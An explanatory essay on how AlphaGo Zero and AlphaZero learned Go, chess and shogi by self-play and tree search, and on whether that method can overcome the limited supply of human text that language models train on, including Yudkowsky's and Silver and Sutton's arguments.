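# AlphaZero's superhuman play without human data, and whether the method carries over to open domains

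## The shortage of human data and the case of AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, presented in December 2017. It learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without studying human games. It started from the rules and random moves, learned by playing against itself, and went on to beat the strongest programs then available in all three games.

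The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents learn first from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. Some people conclude that AI progress must slow once developers have used it up. For the same reason, they doubt that there will be an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI systems. The usual reply is that AlphaZero surpassed every human player without any human data. The strength of this reply depends on how the two kinds of system learn.

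### Learning from human text

Developers build a language model in two stages, starting with *pre-training*. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict each token from the ones before it. Whenever the network gives the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the probability would be higher next time. The resulting network is called the *base model*. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, so the network develops a wide range of abilities from this one simple task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist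 of OpenAI, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pre-training produces.

The standard measure of success is perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the model gave it 50% and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Averaging this value over every token in a test text gives the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure it on text that they have kept out of training, since a model could do well on familiar text by memorising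 it.

Larger training runs need more text because a bigger network has more parameters, and a small body of text cannot determine them all. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, to make the best use of more computation, the size of the network and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a developer with a hundred times more computation should use about ten times more text.

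### The objection from data exhaustion

*Data exhaustion* is the point at which the stock of useful human text no longer grows fast enough to feed larger training runs. The objection to an intelligence explosion that starts from it goes like this:

1. Language models have improved largely because each generation pre-trained on more text than the last.
2. The useful text comes from people, who add to it slowly, while the largest training sets more than double every year.
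3. Training runs will therefore use up the stock within a few years.
4. AI systems that do AI research may write code and run experiments faster, but they cannot make people write more.
5. Progress will then slow to the pace at which new human text arrives, and this includes any progress that AI systems make on their own successors.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that nothing can replace human text. AlphaZero is supposed to be the counterexample.

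The best-known attempt to estimate when human data might run out comes from Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised with figures for 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared an estimate of supply with a projection of demand. They estimated supply by multiplying the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, by the plain text on an average page (some 7,000 bytes) and the number of tokens per byte (about one for every four bytes). After allowing for uncertainty in each input, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is low quality, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without noticeably hurting the model. But a model can usefully read the same text several times, which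 they counted as up to a fivefold increase. These two corrections nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest had around 10 trillion tokens. Four more years at that rate would give about 330 trillion tokens, and five would give about 800 trillion. The forecast therefore puts full use of the stock of human data between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028.

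The forecast date depends far more on whether demand for text keeps growing at its historical rate than on the size of the web. Villalobos and colleagues put the whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach, at 3,100 trillion tokens. That is six times the indexed web, but with demand growing 2.4 times a year, it would delay the date by only about two years. They thought that progress might continue beyond that point through text generated by models, learning carried over from other kinds of data, and more efficient use of the same text. They also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of scaling stalling for lack of data at 10%.

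### Where the matter stood in late 2026

Late 2026 falls at the early edge of that range, and the evidence from then does not suggest that the field has run out of text. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, onward, all measured on the same set of code from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4, released in 2023, about 0.91, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The newest models are below 0.8. As a geometric average, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and a model at 0.76 about 47%. Pachocki wrote that groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics began with an upgrade to a model at roughly 0.76.

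The improvement was very uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, which measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 published models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

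Although the first line alone could suggest that data was running out as predicted, the second makes that hard to believe, at least for code. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation for both lines, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a lot of unused computing power available. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" without claiming to know it is true. It fits reasonably well with OpenAI's own account, which attributes the speed-up mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation.

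The numbers may be unreliable, partly because the test set is small and consists of code, which OpenAI concedes is a poor proxy for the general ability of its older models. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a worry that the figures do not correct for this. The same source reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The one outside check comes from Microsoft, which ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test set with the same tokens and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that a low score is a quirk of one company's models, but it doesn't test whether the kink in the curve is real.

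A falling loss also doesn't show whether the gain came from more human text, better-chosen text, text written by other models, or a better network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate some of these causes. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text collections cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections improved partly through broader scrapes of the web and partly through better filtering. This means models can learn a good deal more from the same human writing, which eases the shortage, but the result also suggests that pre-training depends heavily on the quality of what people wrote.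 The experiments were tiny by industrial standards, at most 10^19 arithmetic operations each, and the relative size of the two gains may be different for large models.

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a training run using the whole effective stock of text would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26, as its chief scientist Jared Kaplan disclosed in December, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on his post. That is at least 500 times less. Since text needs grow with the square root of computation, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, under a twentieth of the stock. This estimate assumes that Anthropic follows the efficient ratio, but it may not, because developers often train a smaller model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. Other companies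 may also train on a larger scale. Still, the shortage looks further off than a reader of the forecast in 2024 would have guessed.

Kaplan's main point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is that pre-training loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which developers teach the base model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. IT之家 reports figures showing how much this stage can add. The index in the last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

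| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, yet their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below o1 and o3. Much of the progress between 2024 and 2025 therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Pre-training on more text largely explains how models improved up to GPT-4, but it explains later progress poorly. The second stage of training uses reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero is the most famous product of that technique.

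### Learning from reward

In pre-training, the network learns to match examples, while in *reinforcement learning* it tries something and receives a numerical score, the *reward*. The training procedure then makes the choices that led to high reward more likely.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole process. Suppose a program keeps a table with one entry for each of the 5,478 positions that can arise, including the empty board. Each entry is an estimate, between −1 and +1, of how the game will end for the player who has just moved, and all entries start at zero. The program also needs a *simulator*, code that takes a position and a move and returns the result. For this game, a few lines of code can do that without error by placing the new mark in its square and checking for three in a row. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

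The program learns by *self-play*, training in which a system produces its own experience by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. On each turn, the program usually picks the move that leads to the highest entry in the table, but occasionally picks a random one to try moves it currently rates poorly. When the game ends, it moves the entry for each position a tenth of the way towards the result for the player concerned. A position at 0 that led to a win goes up to 0.1. If the next game through it ends in a loss, the entry drops to −0.01.

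At first both sides play aimlessly. Eventually one happens to play the winning square after the other has failed to block it, and the table entry for the unblocked position falls. After this happens enough times, the program learns to block. Simple threats then stop working, and wins come only from making two threats at once, until the program learns to prevent those as well. After enough games, with fewer random moves towards the end of training, nearly every game ends in a draw, as it should with correct play. People supplied the rules and the definition of winning, but the program produced all the game records it learned from and could have produced more, limited only by computer time. Go has around 10^170 legal positions, too many for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the entries instead.

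DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions in their online games, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, a result DeepMind published in January 2016, and that March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and beat the versions that had started from human games. AlphaZero followed in December, applying a more general form of the same procedure to chess and shogi as well as Go. The full paper appeared in *Science* a year later.

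No one expects the trained program itself to be useful elsewhere. The network that plays Go for AlphaZero cannot play chess, and DeepMind trained a new one for each game. If anything carries over to language, science or AI research, it is the method of generating experience, scoring it, training on it and repeating. Some people think this method will carry over more or less whole, some think it will work only in games, and some expect it to work only on top of a model that has first learned from human text. Noughts and crosses, chess, shogi and Go all have a simulator that is never wrong, a final score that nobody disputes, and an opponent that improves as fast as the learner. It is therefore unclear whether AlphaZero showed that human data is dispensable or managed without it only because games have these features.

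## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games

The noughts-and-crosses program described above learned only from results. This would be a very slow way to learn Go, because a game lasts around two hundred moves and the result doesn't show which of them were good. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also learned from looking ahead. Before each move, the program searched through hundreds of possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to pick out immediately the moves that the search had found.

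### One network with two outputs

Each program is built around a single neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the board position and θ is the network's parameters. The *policy* p gives a probability for each possible move. The *value* v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is.

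Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for these two jobs, relied on some hand-designed input features, and played fast random games, known as rollouts, to estimate who was winning. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program dropped all three. Its input was the arrangement of black and white stones in the current position and the previous seven, plus a marker for whose turn it was. The parameters started at random values, so p and v were meaningless at first.

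### Looking ahead

The looking ahead uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For every move it has considered, it keeps the probability p that the network gave the move, the number of visits n so far, and the average value Q of the positions that those visits reached. It grows the tree by repeating a short routine, which DeepMind calls a simulation:

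1. Start at the root and keep following the move with the highest score, until the path reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The score of a move is Q + k × p × √N / (1 + n), where N is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point and k is a constant.
2. Run the network on the new position. Store its probabilities on the new branches and take its value v. If the game is over at that point, use the true result under the rules instead.
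3. Go back along the path to the root. At each move, add one to n and include the new value in the average Q, changing its sign at every step because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

The score favours moves that have turned out well so far (high Q) and moves that the network recommends (high p). Its second part shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search eventually returns to neglected moves. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training. The search then produces its own move probabilities, π, by dividing each move's visits by the total. Visit counts are more reliable than average results, because a move tried three times may have a high average by luck, while a move with 500 visits has kept its lead as the search checked alternatives.

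During training, the program picks each move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. DeepMind also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the root so that the search would sometimes explore moves the network had rated unlikely. In matches, the program plays the most visited move.

The same program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game then becomes a training example made up of the position, the search probabilities π from that turn, and z as seen by the player who was about to move. The training procedure adjusts θ to reduce this loss:

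l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error between the game's result and the network's prediction of it. The term −π · log p is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. Developers of language models use the same measure for next-token prediction, with human text as the target instead of the search's probabilities. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, discourages very large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which produce better examples, and the cycle repeats.

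After each round of training, AlphaGo Zero matched the new network against the best one so far, and used the new network to generate self-play games only if it won at least 55% of the match games. AlphaZero dropped this safeguard and always generated games with the latest parameters.

### One position worked through

Suppose the player to move has four legal moves and the network values the position at +0.10, slightly better than even. These figures are invented, but they fit the formula above with k set to 1.5.

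| Move | Network's probability p | Visits after 800 simulations | Average value Q | New target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 200 | +0.21 | 25% |
| B | 30% | 80 | +0.16 | 10% |
| C | 15% | 504 | +0.31 | 63% |
| D | 5% | 16 | +0.20 | 2% |

The network gives A a probability of 0.50 and C a probability of 0.15, so most early visits go to A. If A has 60 visits and C has 15 after 100 simulations, and their averages already match the table, the score of A is 0.21 + 1.5 × 0.50 × 10/61, or about 0.33. The score of C is 0.31 + 1.5 × 0.15 × 10/16, or about 0.45. The next simulation therefore goes through C, and so do most of the remaining 700 as long as C keeps its lead.

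The policy part of the loss for this position is 1.55. Its minimum for this target is 0.95, reached when the network's probabilities match the search's exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of C and lowers that of A, but only a little at a time, because the same parameters are used for every other position. If the player goes on to win, the value part of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and training raises v. If the player loses, the value part is (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21, and training lowers v.

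The policy target for move C stays at 63% even if the player blunders forty moves later and loses. In a method that learned from results alone, that loss would count as evidence against C.

### Why the search is a better player than the network

A position is usually easier to evaluate a few moves later. The network may miss a capture that is three moves away, but once those moves are on the board the loss is obvious. When the search reaches the end of a game, it doesn't need an estimate, because the rules give the exact result. Early in training, these finished positions are the only reliable source of information. The network first learns to evaluate positions near the end of a game. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those evaluations, and accurate evaluation gradually spreads back towards the opening.

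Researchers call this pattern *policy iteration*. The program estimates how well its current way of playing does from each position, uses the estimates to choose better moves, and repeats. In a small game with an exact table of estimates, this provably arrives at perfect play. Nobody has such a proof for a neural network, and a network that consistently misjudges some type of position will also skew the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's tree search copes with such errors better than alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs. Alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at each turn, so it can pass a single badly wrong evaluation up to the root of the search tree. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so the mistakes tend to cancel out.

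Comparing the same network's play with and without tree search shows most clearly how much the search adds. Liu and Wang (2026) collect the Elo ratings in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it played its preferred move without looking ahead, and 5,185 with tree search. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one, although ratings that far apart are only rough. Top professionals are rated around 3,600 to 3,800. If the scales are comparable, the network alone was weaker than the best humans, and AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only with the search.

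This gap makes π useful as a training target. At every turn, the network learns from what a much stronger player, the same network using search, would have done in that position. The result of a Go game carries at most one bit of information, and a program learning from results alone has to use it to judge about two hundred moves. The search supplies probabilities for up to 362 moves at each turn. The result is still necessary because nothing else ties the value estimates to winning.

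### AlphaGo Zero's results

According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. For the match, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 across several machines.

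A longer run with a larger network lasted 40 days and about 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against professionals. DeepMind published no games between AlphaGo Zero and human professionals, so the claim that it surpassed them is inferred from its wins over programs that had already done so. With margins this large, the inference is fairly safe.

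During its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard Go ideas and then, as Silver and Hassabis report, developed unconventional strategies.

### The same network taught by human games

For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict strong players' moves, using records from the online server that had supplied the first AlphaGo with its games. This network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught one, and at first it also played better. But the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, and Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the researchers as saying that it "performed much better overall". They suspected that it was learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

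If the program generated games at a steady rate, it played about 1.6 million in 24 hours. Human records therefore gave the network a head start that self-play could make up in a day. The best predictor of a strong amateur's moves isn't necessarily the best player, because accurate prediction includes predicting mistakes. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who took no part in the work, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine. He said that a program that learns to imitate people can at best imitate them, and will miss insights that nobody has had.

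DeepMind's comparison is narrower than people often suggest, because it set a network trained only on human games against one trained only by self-play. AlphaGo Master is a better guide to what happens when a program does both, since it began with human games and then improved through a version of the same self-play method. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11, but it also still used hand-designed features and rollouts. The published match doesn't show how much of the difference came from those, or from the amount of training each program had, rather than from the human games. In Go, human data clearly made the early stages of training faster, but it is harder to say whether it did any lasting harm.

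### AlphaZero's results

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi with as few changes as possible. A Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero had been able to get eight training positions out of each one. AlphaZero did not do this because chess and shogi have no such symmetry. It also had to allow for draws. DeepMind used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise, which depended on how many legal moves a game typically offers.

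Training for each game ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The times in the table are short because of this hardware. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games that the 5,000 TPUs generated in nine hours.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
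| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time per move in training | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| First program overtaken | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |
| Opponent in the 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs, and Elmo, the 2017 champion in shogi. In Go, it played the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the stronger version trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues note that DeepMind had trained the stronger version about a hundred times longer than AlphaZero, which they did not try to repeat.

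Stockfish at that time evaluated a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights that people had tuned over many years. It examined about 70 million positions a second, against 80 thousand for AlphaZero. In shogi, Elmo examined 35 million and AlphaZero 40 thousand. AlphaZero examined nearly 900 times fewer positions than either program, but made up for this by choosing them much better.

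Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often in a large online database, and that it played all of them frequently in self-play. They then had the program play Stockfish 100 times from each opening. AlphaZero won 290 of the 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Chess programmers objected almost at once to the match conditions, which gave each side exactly one minute per move. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), the AI researcher José Camacho-Collados points out that nearly all competitions, for people and programs alike, give each player a total time for the game and let them divide it up. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and the fixed minute made that work useless.

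Tord Romstad, one of those developers, also complained that the version of Stockfish was a year old. It ran on 64 processor threads, many more than anyone had tested properly, but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already evaluated, which he thought was far too little. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. Others noted that Stockfish had no opening book, the library of prepared first moves that it would normally use. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had run on much more powerful hardware. DeepMind had published only ten of the 100 games, so outsiders couldn't check much.

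The full paper in *Science*, a year later, answered most of this with a new match of 1,000 games. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports that each side had three hours for the game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same setup as in the computer chess championship, with 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish, with nearly identical results, and against a variant with a strong opening book. The book helped Stockfish win a fair number of games as White, but not the match. AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and fell behind only at a thirtieth.

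This answers most of the 2017 objections, but not the one about hardware. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs as well as 44 CPU cores, and Stockfish could not have used TPUs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) say in *AlphaZero* that one of these TPUs runs a network about as fast as a high-end graphics card of the time, though the two are not directly comparable. There is no obviously fair way to equalise the hardware. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, thought AlphaZero would probably lose to Stockfish 10, then the latest version, under championship conditions.

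The exact margin in chess matters less to the question of learning without human data than it did to chess players. Nobody disputed that a program had gone from random moves to roughly the level of the world's best chess software without seeing a human game. The 2018 results for shogi and Go were also close to the earlier ones, with AlphaZero winning 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

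### Replications

DeepMind never released its trained networks, so the best check on its claims has been other people's attempts to reproduce them. ChessBase's *the full alphazero paper is published at long last* (2018) reports that the *Science* paper came with sample code, which helped. Leela Zero, an open-source Go project, began soon after the AlphaGo Zero paper, with volunteers generating self-play games on their home computers. Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess and for a while was roughly as strong as Stockfish. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, published in 2019, reached superhuman strength in Go and documented many of the settings that DeepMind had left unclear.

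Stockfish has since pulled ahead of Leela Chess Zero and is now the strongest chess program. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to its fast conventional search, and they later trained versions of that network partly on Leela's self-play games.

David Wu's KataGo (2019) showed that much of DeepMind's computation had been unnecessary. It passed the final strength of ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, which Wu estimated was about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. Some of the saving came from getting more information out of each game by training the network to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end, as well as who would win. KataGo learned without human games, but it did use some human knowledge about Go, including input features specific to the game.

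These projects used tree search to generate their training targets. QZero, a program that Liu and Wang of the Chinese company NetEase presented in January 2026, trains without it. Its single network estimates how the game will end after each possible move. The training target for a move is roughly the value of the next position to the opponent, with the sign reversed. The same network calculates that value by averaging over the opponent's likely replies. There is also a small bonus for unpredictable play. On the last move of the game, the target is the actual result. QZero therefore gets a target at every move, as AlphaZero does, but it looks only one move ahead in the game it actually played.

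This way of learning is fragile because the targets at first come from an untrained network. In all three attempts, QZero's outputs collapsed to identical values and stayed there. Liu and Wang then added an initial training phase in which the network learns only from final results, as in noughts and crosses, and all three further attempts worked.

After five months of training on seven 2018-model graphics cards, QZero settled at the amateur rank of 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, whose network was rated about 2,200 without search and about 1,500 points higher with it. QZero was still improving when the experiment ended. The result is good evidence that a program can learn Go from scratch without looking ahead, but very little evidence that it can become superhuman that way. Liu and Wang stress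 that their method needs no model of the environment. QZero did play all its training games inside a program that determined which moves were legal and scored the final position, but it never used that program to try out a move before making it.

### What the systems were given

Silver and colleagues list everything AlphaZero knew about a game in advance. Apart from the rules, it was very little: an arrangement of inputs and outputs that matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length for games. But the rules themselves supplied a great deal, and so did the type of game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both had:

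1. **Exact rules.** The program always knew the complete position, which moves were legal and when the game was over. DeepMind set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so the network did not have to learn legality.
2. **A cheap simulator.** The rules also told the search what position would follow from any sequence of moves, without error and at almost no cost. The program could try a line of play, take it back and try another, hundreds of times before committing itself to a move. (DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model to search with, but still practised in the real game.)
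3. **A final result that nobody can dispute.** A short calculation on the last position gives the score. In Go it counts each side's stones and the empty points they surround, and in chess it checks for mate or a draw. The number that training increased was the same thing as success in the game.
4. **A symmetrical opponent.** One network could play both sides, because both players have the same aim and one's gain is the other's loss. The opponent was therefore always exactly as strong as the learner, and it improved at the same rate without anyone having to find a better one.
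5. **A fixed set of moves.** The network had one output for each possible move, 362 in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. The search could therefore give every option a probability and a visit count, and the complete list never changed.

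## The case that machines can do without human data

Starting from only the rules of Go, AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play better than people had learned to play over centuries. Some AI researchers conclude that human knowledge is easier to replace than it looks, in Go and other fields, and that a shortage of human text will not hold machines back for long. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in 2017 as an argument about how fast AI could progress. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has since started a research programme and a company based on it.

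### Yudkowsky's argument from Go

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that an intelligence explosion is likely. In 2008 he debated the question with Robin Hanson, an economist who expected AI to improve more gradually. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson thought that the general design of a learning system mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components built by many companies. If so, no single lab could pull far ahead, because it would need other people's knowledge and components for every new field.

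In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written the month DeepMind published the program, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence against the idea that AI progress needs many specialised parts. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability.) Go players had spent centuries developing tactics and joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge, yet it was simpler than the versions that did and played better. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them, without any AI system improving itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

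Yudkowsky summed up his view with the line "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". That is too strong, since AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people already played. But his argument only needs a machine to be able to recreate such knowledge quickly and cheaply, and in Go it did. He is also right that the method was simple, because volunteers and other companies reproduced it within two years. But a lab whose method is that easy to copy may not stay ahead for long, which counts against another part of his view.

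One objection is that Go is a closed system, whose rules contain everything there is to know. Yudkowsky replies that Go was just as closed for people, who still needed centuries to learn to play it. A critic can respond that people could learn many facts about the real world only by observing it over a very long time. Yudkowsky thinks this would protect us from rapid progress only under a demanding assumption, that these facts are hard to learn even for a machine that can do centuries of human learning in three days, and that the machine can't pick them up quickly from people, even though people pick them up from one another. He calls this assumption "world-wrecking", because he thinks the world ends if it is false, and asks its defenders to write it down and look out for evidence against it.

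Comparing centuries of human play with AlphaGo Zero's three days of training overstates how efficiently the program learned. It played 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who plays two games a day for fifty years plays 36,500, so the program had about 130 lifetimes of experience. It learned quickly because it could play quickly, and it probably learned less from each game than a talented person does. Learning less from each attempt doesn't matter when practice is nearly free, but it matters a great deal when each attempt is a drug trial.

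Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He argues that if even systems as general as people were going to improve slowly and one field at a time, a system without that generality shouldn't have improved so fast. But Go programs may have improved quickly because they had only one narrow task to learn, and Hanson replied that success in one game was weak evidence about AI in general.

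### Silver and Sutton's argument from experience

Yudkowsky didn't say how a machine would learn about the world without human data. Silver has tried to explain this with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who supervised Silver's doctorate. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces their argument to Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which claimed that the biggest advances in AI came from systems with a lot of computation and little built-in human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero fits the claim well, because it overtook its human-taught rival within a day despite the rival's head start.

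Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually dwarf the human data used today. They give two reasons for thinking that human data sets a ceiling. One is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong system. They wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That claim has not held up, because OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than in the years before, at least at predicting code.

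The other reason is that human data, however much of it is left, can't contain theorems that nobody has proved or technologies that nobody has invented. Silver and Sutton imagine training a system on human reasoning from different periods. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem through spirits, with data from 1,000 years ago through God, and with data from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. They argue that a system that can't do this will only echo what people already believe.

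That argument is sound for facts that only an experiment can reveal, but weaker for discoveries that follow from what people already know. A model could learn something new without running an experiment by combining two published results that nobody had put together. So human data may limit what a model can learn in physics or medicine, but limit it much less, or not at all, in mathematics.

To get past the limits of human data, Silver and Sutton want data that improves as the system does. If developers write a program to generate training examples, a strong enough system will soon have nothing left to learn from them. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the learner. Silver and Sutton expect the same of an agent that acts in the world, because a more capable agent will attempt harder things and see new consequences. Their main example outside games is AlphaProof,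 a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more.

### Rewards from consequences

Go programs learn from the results of their games, while chatbots usually learn from people's judgements. A person reads the model's answers and says which is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Silver and Sutton call this *prejudgement*, because the person scores the answer before anyone has acted on it. They think it limits the system to ideas that its judges can appreciate. AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. If its reward had depended on experts' opinions of each move, it might have learned to avoid those strategies.

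"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes *grounded rewards*, which come from measuring what happened after the agent acted. People can still provide the measurement, as long as they report on results.

| Goal | Prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| A better cake | An expert rates the recipe | Someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted |
| Better health | An expert rates the advice | Resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity |
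| Learning Spanish | An expert rates the teaching | The student's exam results |
| A stronger material | An expert rates the proposed experiment | Tensile strength in a materials simulator |

Silver and Sutton think such signals are plentiful, and list costs, error rates, profits, exam results, energy use and many others. In 2021, they and two colleagues argued that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce broad intelligence, because success would require many skills. Silver and Sutton admit that a single fixed reward would be a poor way to build an assistant, which has to pursue whatever its user wants.

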